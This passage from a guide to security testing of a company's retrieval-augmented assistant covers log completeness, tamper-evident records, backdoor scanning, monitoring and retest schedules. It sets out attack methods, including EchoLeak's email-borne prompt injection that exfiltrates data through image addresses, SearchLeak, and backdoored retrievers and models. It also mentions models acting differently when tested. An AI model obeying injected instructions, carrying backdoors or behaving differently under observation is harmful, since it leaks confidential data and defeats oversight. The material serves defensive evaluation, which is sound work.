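Suppose 12 of the 300 runs had ended in a timeout. A tester who drops them can report no leaks in 288 runs, but if all 12 involved a leak, the rate would be 12 in 300, or 4%. The reviewer should get all 12 traces and the reason for each exclusion. Some traces may still be usable. The retriever finishes before the model starts, so the list of chunks may be complete even if the answer is missing.

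Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before analysing 1,247 transcripts. That suited their study of why AI agents refused tasks or gave up on them. In a security test, however, an attack may cause a crash, for example when a planted document makes the system run out of memory. Deleting those runs would remove successful attacks from the results.

Sometimes the records no longer exist. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026), a review of research on attacks against AI search, handles this well by disclosing that its exact search terms and the number of excluded papers were not kept. It therefore calls itself non-systematic and claims only that some evidence is missing from the 39 sources it kept. Similarly, a tester who has lost the traces for the legal documents can still make a claim about HR.

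The company's engineers issue release 4.2.1 to fix the connector fault. The tester repeats case R-017, and the HR chunk no longer appears, which shows that the fix worked for one file. The tester should also move files between other folders, repeat the full check of every group against every document, and ask 60 new questions. NAAIMES recommends using separate data for adjusting an evaluation and for the final result. The same reasoning applies to fixes, because an engineer who has seen the failing questions may repair only those cases.

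The package should keep the failed trace, a description of the change and the results of the retest. The claim about release 4.2 remains false, and the company needs a new claim about 4.2.1. If a tester overwrites the old result, the next reviewer cannot tell that the connector has had trouble with moved files before.

### Why logs need their own test

According to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft 365 automatically records employees' use of Copilot for customers who have auditing switched on. An investigator can use these records to find out who read a file through the assistant. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, was testing a product that relied on these records. He noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and used it in an answer without the audit log recording the access.

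In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman writes that he reported the gap in the audit log on 4 July and that Microsoft told him a full fix would come on 17 August. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but gave it no CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. According to heise's *AI assistant*, another researcher had described the problem at a security conference a year earlier, and customers can no longer trace some of the earlier access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports that in a separate test after the fix, the records did list the files.

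If a company searched its log during those months and found no access to a confidential file, it couldn't conclude that nobody had read the file. Tests of Copilot's answers wouldn't have revealed the gap in the log. To test a log, the tester opens known files through the assistant, from known accounts and at known times, then looks for each access in the log. The test should include refusals, timeouts and answers from the cache, because software often handles these in separate code.

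The tester also has to compare the traces with a record from a different system. Suppose the company has 300 traces but the index's log contains 318 searches. The extra 18 could be debugging runs, which NAAIMES advises evaluators to label as such, or failed attempts the tester left out. Zhao recommends comparing two records in both directions, since each may contain entries the other lacks.

Gaps of this kind also occur in research software. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the records kept by harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and log their actions. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used harness SWE-agent saved records that lacked some of the model's requests, although nobody had tampered with the harness. It rejected certain replies from the model without recording the reply or the rejection, so each record looked complete.

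### Altered records and who holds them

Someone can still alter a complete log before the reviewer sees it. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a standard format for evaluations of AI agents, acknowledges that its current reports are unsigned, so anyone who handles them could edit them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tools that record what agents do, found no mention of protection against tampering in the descriptions it reviewed.

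The usual protection is a hash chain. If $e_i$ is the $i$th trace and $H$ the hash function, each hash also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ means that the two are joined. A change to trace 40 then changes its own hash and every later one. But *AuditWeave* (2026), which applies this method to AI workflows, concedes that someone who controls the storage could alter a trace and recalculate the whole chain. The tester can prevent this by sending the latest hash to the reviewer each evening. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a more formal version with timestamps from a trusted service.

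A hash chain cannot detect a record that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a made-up sentence. The chain verified all 28 records.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered records. The researchers altered copies of 115 records in one place each and mixed them with the originals. By majority vote, human readers identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. The most reliable of the three language models the researchers tested identified 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Comparing the log with a second one that the researchers kept outside the harness worked far better. In a later set of runs, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

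For the company's assistant, the index's log and the model provider's record of calls could serve as second logs, as long as the tester can't edit them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares the ideal arrangement to an aircraft's flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The paper proposes special hardware for this purpose, which seems excessive for an internal assistant. Having another department hold the second log would probably be enough.

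### Traces that are too sensitive to share

A full trace can do harm. The one above contains text from an HR document, so anyone who reads it learns what the permission filter should have hidden. Traces of planted-page tests include successful attacks that an employee could copy. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) advises screening traces for personal data, credentials and security-sensitive material before release. Keeping traces also creates legal risk, because a court may order a company to hand over files listed in its records.

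The tester can redact a trace by replacing each chunk's text with its hash. A reviewer can then confirm that the chunk in the trace matches the one in the index without reading either. If the hidden text is a sum in whole pounds below £100,000, a computer can hash every possibility in under a second and find the match, so the tester should add a long secret string to short values before hashing them. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) adds that the length of a record can reveal what kind of data it holds. Redaction also prevents some checks, such as whether the answer paraphrased the document.

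At least one reviewer should therefore read the full text under supervision, perhaps on the company's own computer and without taking copies. Others can rely on her report and the hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar division for public grants. Outsiders could verify, without seeing the model, that the agency evaluated the submitted file with the approved model and left the output unchanged.

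A tester can withhold a test set by describing the attacks in general terms and keeping their wording from the developers until the final run. This protects both the test and the system. A planned ECP mode would let software check expected answers that the development team can't read. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a US government programme that tests models on previously unseen data.

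The danger is a good reason not to publish traces, but it doesn't justify failing to keep them or withholding them from all reviewers. The company should store them under the same permissions as the most sensitive document they contain and set a date for deleting them.

### Official guidance and law

NIST's guidance on reporting, AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public version on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NAAIMES still cited that version in July. The draft covers automated benchmarks, and the NAAIMES guide based on it explicitly excludes adversarial security testing, so testers of RAG systems can use the reporting practices but need another source for choosing attacks.

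Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the three practices evaluators should follow when reporting results: giving the uncertainty of the results, sharing the details and data of the evaluation, and qualifying their claims. The NIST draft suggests reporting results for individual test items as well as averages, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to call transcripts a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of AI agents. Case R-017 supports their position, because neither the average nor the recorded score for that question revealed the leak.

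With these practices, the company might replace "300 retrieval runs, no leaks" with this summary: "In release 4.2.1, a staff account retrieved no HR or legal chunk with any of 60 new questions (95% upper bound of 5%). Release 4.2 failed on one question because of a connector fault. We did not test the shared mailboxes."

Annex IV of the EU AI Act sets out the technical documentation for high-risk systems, including the testing procedures, test data and metrics, cybersecurity measures, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The documentation duty takes effect on the same dates as the Act's logging duty, which Zhao gives as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. An assistant that only answers questions about company policy probably isn't high-risk, but one that helps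 managers decide on promotions or dismissals could be.

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. It renamed the project on 20 October 2026 to follow an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project has so far produced a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. NIST has not yet published a draft of the overlay closest to RAG systems, the one planned for assistants based on language models, so reviewers still have to work out how the general controls apply.

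## What testing before deployment cannot establish

Release 4.2.1 passed its retest, and the security manager now has to decide whether the whole company may use it. Her evidence covers one version of the software, one snapshot of the index and the attacks the tester tried. Employees will use the assistant for months while its documents and models keep changing, and attackers can try attacks that the tester didn't.

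### Attacks nobody has tried

The bounds on success rates apply only to attacks like those in the sample, so they don't cover an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

The tester can make a narrower claim that gives the kind of attack, the effort and the date. For example, the tester could write, "By 20 March, two testers who had read the filter's source code had spent ten days trying to plant false severance terms. Their best attack worked on 3 of 100 new questions." A reviewer can use this to judge how much harder a real attacker would have to try.

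After release, outside researchers may report weaknesses, particularly if the company invites reports and pays for them. The manager can also ask what an unknown attack could achieve. If the assistant's output cannot leave the company's network, a new kind of hidden instruction might still produce a false answer, but it couldn't send HR files to an outsider.

Even a familiar attack may work more or less often after release than in testing, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

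### Changes after the test

If employees add 50 documents every working day, the corpus will grow from 20,000 documents to 23,000 in 60 working days. Neither the attack tests nor the full permission check will have covered the 3,000 new documents, which will make up 13% of the corpus.

The tester can still test the mechanism that handles new documents. For example, the tester might run 40 trials with files of every type, saved by every route and moved between folders, and find that every file receives the right access list within an hour. This is useful evidence because later files will go through the same code. It is weaker than a full check because an engineer may not foresee every case, and the fault in release 4.2 appeared only when somebody moved a file. Running the permission script every night checks the documents employees actually add, but a wrong access list could expose a file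 for up to a day.

An attack test can also give a different result after documents are added or deleted. For example, if HR deletes three correct pages about severance from the wiki, a planted page will have less to contradict it and may mislead the model more often.

A provider may also alter a rented model without notice, so a test result applies only to the dates of the runs. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes helps, but the provider may still adjust the filters around the model.

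A small set of attacks, repeated every day, can reveal large changes. If a model that resisted all 50 planted pages begins to follow 5% of such pages, and the results are independent, one day's run has a 92% chance of showing at least one successful attack. If the model begins to follow only 1% of them, the chance is about 40%.

The supplier of a complete assistant may also add features after a company buys it. If the supplier turns on web search, for example, anyone with a website can put text into the prompt. Participants in workshops that NIST held in 2025, reported by Rao and colleagues, said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check that each new feature complied with policy before it went live.

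### Dormant triggers

A company that downloads a retriever or a language model has to trust whoever trained it. A malicious trainer can build in a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger, so testing can miss the backdoor.

A RAG system with a backdoor can perform much worse when a question contains the trigger. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, put backdoors into two retrievers and left the corpus unchanged. On questions without the trigger, the F1 score for answer quality changed by at most 1.92 points. With the trigger, it fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points.

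An attacker can also combine a backdoored retriever with planted documents. In experiments with assistants that write software, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, planted vulnerable code that made up less than 0.05% of the knowledge base. The backdoored retriever placed this code among the top five results in 51.29% of the targeted cases, while its performance on other queries hardly changed. A tester who tried the planted code with a clean retriever, and the backdoored retriever with clean documents, would have found little wrong with either. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGLeak*, backdoored the answering model instead, making it leak retrieved documents.

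Testing for backdoors also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no tester with realistic computing power can find by querying the model. For two simple types of model, it proves under similar assumptions that the trainer can plant a backdoor that such a tester can't detect even by inspecting the whole model and its training data.

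Scanners find some backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner detected 36 of 41 language models with backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner depends on the suspect model outputting memorised training examples when it generates text without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a trial of this idea on a model whose trigger was a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

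A clean scan shows only that one scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect. The manager should also ask who trained each model and on what data. A hash that matches the publisher's shows that nobody altered the model file in transit, but the publisher could still have planted a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure, but they consider this much harder when the customer also depends on the trainer's expertise.

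The company can limit the damage without finding the trigger. If the permission filter runs before the search, in code separate from both models, a triggered retriever still can't return a chunk that the asker isn't allowed to read. But it could omit the correct severance policy from her results.

### Hidden parts and slow leaks

The company's tester can't inspect the model provider's servers. If the provider's cache sometimes mixed up two customers' answers under heavy load, thousands of test runs at a quiet time might never reveal the fault. The tester can claim only that no marker string from one account appeared in another account's answers in a stated number of runs.

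For anything more, the manager needs evidence from the supplier, such as an independent audit, a history of incidents or access to logs. This evidence can also be incomplete, as the Copilot audit records were. In the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information, so the supplier may not know everything either.

Testing before deployment may be too short to reveal a slow leak, even if the tester can see every component. An employee who asks two questions each working day sends about 500 a year, and colleagues can pool what they learn. If the company lets each employee learn up to 10 of the 40 facts in its negotiating handbook, four employees who ask about different parts could collect them all.

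A test can support a claim about a fixed number of people and questions, such as "three accounts that asked 200 questions each and shared the answers learned 14 of the 40 facts". After release, the retrieval log gives better evidence if someone counts how many different chunks of each sensitive document each person and department has received over several months. But a log that links a year of questions to named employees is itself sensitive. Rao and colleagues list the burden of long-term tracking and the risk to privacy among the obstacles to monitoring.

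### How staff respond

Some tests pass under OWASP AI Exchange's procedure only because staff would respond to an alert in time, so any security claim based on them depends on people as well as software.

A drill can show that the engineer on duty on 14 May disconnected the wiki 25 minutes after an unannounced alert, but not what a different engineer would do on a public holiday, with real data leaving the company and a manager objecting to switching the assistant off. Repeated drills at awkward hours and records of how staff handled earlier incidents are better evidence than one successful drill.

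A drill can also reveal that nobody has decided how to respond to an incident. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly, and others asked who was responsible for fixing incidents. The company should decide in advance who may disconnect a document source or shut down the assistant without asking permission.

### EchoLeak and the limits of component tests

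In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack by Reddy and Gujral (2025), reports that Microsoft deployed a fix in May and that the details became public on 11 June. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

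*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, describes how an employee could trigger a data leak without clicking on anything. She only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve an email containing the attack's instructions. Copilot then followed those instructions and put private text into the address of an image, and the text left the company when the browser tried to load the image.

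Several safeguards should have prevented this:

| Safeguard | What went wrong | Separate test that could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | It missed instructions that seemed to address the human reader | Harmless instructions in many styles, including ordinary business email |
| Filter that removes outside links | It missed some less common ways of writing links and images | Every notation that the chat window can display |
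| List of sites from which the browser may load images | One listed Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from other sites | Ask each listed service to contact the tester's server |
| References to sources | Copilot could leave out the email it had used | Compare the sources named in the answer with the retrieval log |

The table omits retrieval because retrieval worked as designed. Copilot is meant to search a user's mailbox and files together, so an outsider's email and confidential documents could end up in the same prompt.

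A tester could have run all four tests, which look obvious in hindsight, but testers judge a component against a description of its own job. The list would have passed a test that checked only whether the browser blocked images from unlisted sites. The Teams service would probably have passed its tests too, since it fetched content as intended. It became dangerous only because Copilot could write private text into the address that the service fetched.

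Testing each defence separately can also make a fault look minor. An engineer who found the gap in the link filter might have given it a low priority because the browser would still block images from outside sites. A classifier can also pass its test with a small failure rate, even though an attacker can keep sending emails until one gets through.

A test of the whole chain would check the broader claim that no email from outside can cause a request to reach an outside server. The tester could send harmless emails, ask Copilot about them and watch the server's log for requests. This would still cover only the routes the tester tried. Ravia writes that the researchers first found a route through SharePoint, which required the employee to accept an invitation, and then found the Teams route, which didn't. If Microsoft had closed only the SharePoint route, a repeat of the SharePoint attack would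 have failed, but the system would still have been vulnerable.

The general pattern wasn't new either. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, noted that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. A tester therefore had good reason to look for a chain of this kind, even though they couldn't have predicted the exact one.

### SearchLeak a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-42824). It is easy to confuse with EchoLeak because both attacks sent private text out in the address of an image. Instead of a planted email, SearchLeak used a link to Microsoft's own website. When the victim clicked it, Copilot's enterprise search treated part of the link's address as instructions.

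Copilot had a safeguard that turned any image in an answer into harmless text. It ran only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to the search engine Bing, a permitted site, and a Bing service then contacted the attacker's server.

Tests with planted documents would have missed SearchLeak, because the attacker added nothing to the corpus. A tester who saved only finished answers would have seen harmless text and recorded a pass. The tester would have had to watch network requests while Copilot was still generating its answer to find the fault.

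The attack chain built by Varonis, a security company, needed all three weaknesses, as the company argues, but an attacker may be able to replace a missing link. The EchoLeak researchers did this when they moved from SharePoint to Teams. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. This doesn't prove that the Bing weakness existed then, but a test of every listed service might have found it, whereas a retest of only the Teams route would not have examined Bing.

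### Why testing is still worth the trouble

No number of passed tests can rule out the next EchoLeak, but testing is still worth paying for because it can show that a claim is false. That result doesn't depend on any assumption about unknown attacks. The trace of case R-017, for example, showed that the claim about release 4.2 was false.

Tests also catch old faults that return. Once somebody has written a check that no permitted service will contact an outside server on request, the company can run it before every release. If an engineer who has never heard of EchoLeak adds a service that does this two years later, the check will catch the fault.

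Where software follows a fixed rule, as the permission filter does, a test can even cover every case for one snapshot.

The sceptic has a point about budgets. After the first few hundred attack questions, the company will probably benefit more from spending an hour removing a feature it doesn't need than from running another thousand questions of the same kind.

### Restricting what an attack can do

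Willison describes the danger as a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft, including by methods that nobody has invented yet.

The simplest choice for the invented company is to block the route by which data could leak. The chat window could show answers as plain text and load nothing from links or images. If the assistant also has no tools that send data elsewhere, a tester can check this restriction without knowing what an attacker might write. Alternatively, the company could give the three shared mailboxes their own assistant with no access to internal files.

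Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents in the prompt, for example by putting labels around the outside content and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. Labels give weaker protection than separate assistants because the model may ignore them. With separate assistants, however, an employee who wants to compare a supplier's email with the company's contract would have to do it herself.

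A restriction prevents only the harm it addresses. Even if a system cannot send data out, a planted page can still cause it to tell a warehouse employee, wrongly, that she will get two weeks' severance.

### Staged release

The company can let 50 employees use the assistant first, then 500, then everyone. If each person in the first group asks two questions a day for ten working days, the group will ask 1,000 real questions. A fault that affects one question in 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of appearing, and it would affect at most 50 people.

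The company should check the retrieval logs of the first group of users against the source permissions, so that somebody notices if the system retrieves documents those users are not allowed to read. The group should include people from several departments and some long-serving employees, whose access rights are the least tidy. Before each stage, the company should write down which results would stop the release.

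A trial with 50 colleagues reveals accidents better than attacks, because probably none of them wants to steal from the company, and outsiders might not know that the assistant exists.

### Monitoring and its weaknesses

Monitoring means continuing to measure the system while it is in use. The company can search answers for marker strings, repeat the permission check, run the daily attack set and look for users who retrieve unusually many chunks from one document. Unlike a test before release, these checks cover the actual documents, models and users.

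But monitoring can also fail. Rao and colleagues' report collects obstacles to monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. One obstacle practitioners reported was a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. The report doesn't measure how often monitoring fails, so it shows what can go wrong but not how likely each problem is.

Leaks are harder to investigate when logs are scattered across systems. To reconstruct a single leak, the invented company might need records from the index, the model provider, the chat window and the staff directory. If the records don't share an identifier for each question, an investigator has to match them by time. The company should try this with a known question before an emergency.

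Another difficulty is that once the system is in use, nobody has written the correct answer to each employee's question, so a gradual rise in false answers may go unnoticed. During a test, the tester knows what the seeded memo contains and can compare answers with it. Practitioners also found it hard to decide what level of performance to treat as normal and how large a departure should prompt a review.

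False alarms can make the problem worse. If employees ask 2,000 questions a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them, someone has to read 10 false alarms a day. If there is one real attack in a month of 20 working days, that person will read about 200 false alarms that month.

Monitoring can also miss an attack because the activity looks normal. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent their requests through Microsoft services, and EchoLeak could stop Copilot from mentioning the malicious email. A monitor that flagged only connections to unfamiliar sites would probably have missed both.

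### When old evidence expires

Participants in the NIST workshops disagreed more about when to re-evaluate systems than about the need to do so, and what should trigger a new evaluation remains an open question. For a RAG system, it makes sense to retest both after certain events and on set dates. A change to the parser should trigger a retest at once. Scheduled retests are also necessary because the company may never learn of a change the provider makes.

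Retesting everything after every change would take so much work that engineers might stop reporting small changes. A new prompt template can alter how the model treats planted text, but it doesn't affect who may read a chunk, so the permission results remain valid. The table is a reasonable starting point for the invented company. The 90-day limit is a judgement, and a system that can send email or change records should have a shorter one.

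| Change | Evidence that expires | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| New answering model, or a change by its provider | Rates for false answers, obeyed instructions, copied text and refusals | Planted pages, hidden instructions, extraction and harmless questions |
| New embedding model or re-ranker | Ranks of planted documents, similarity thresholds and text-recovery results | Rewritten planted pages on a new snapshot, text recovery from embeddings, and a check of the model's origin |
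| New parser, splitter or connector | Results for ingestion, permissions and deletion | Invisible text, moved files, deletions, corrections and the full permission check |
| New document source or file type | Any claim to have covered the whole corpus | All five layers for that source, using a route open to a real attacker |
| Reorganised groups or a new staff directory | Permission results | Full permission check, and revoked access with an old session still open |
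| New prompt template | Results for prompt assembly and the model | Planted instructions, forged labels and harmless questions |
| New chat window, link format or permitted site | Claims that data can't leave through an answer | Every link and image notation, every permitted service, and network requests during generation |
| New tool, such as sending email | Estimates of the harm an attack can do | Planted instructions that try to use the tool, and approval steps |
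| New or adjusted security filter | Attack success and usefulness with the filter on | Clean and poisoned retrieval, each with the filter off and on |
| Newly published attack or an incident elsewhere | Claims that the system resists that kind of attack | A harmless version adapted to the company's system, including other routes to the same result |
| New on-call team or response plan | Claims that depend on a fast response | Unannounced drill, including the decision to shut the assistant down |
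| 90 days without a recorded change | Results that assume the provider and the corpus stayed the same | Daily attack set in full, permission check, and a sample of new documents |
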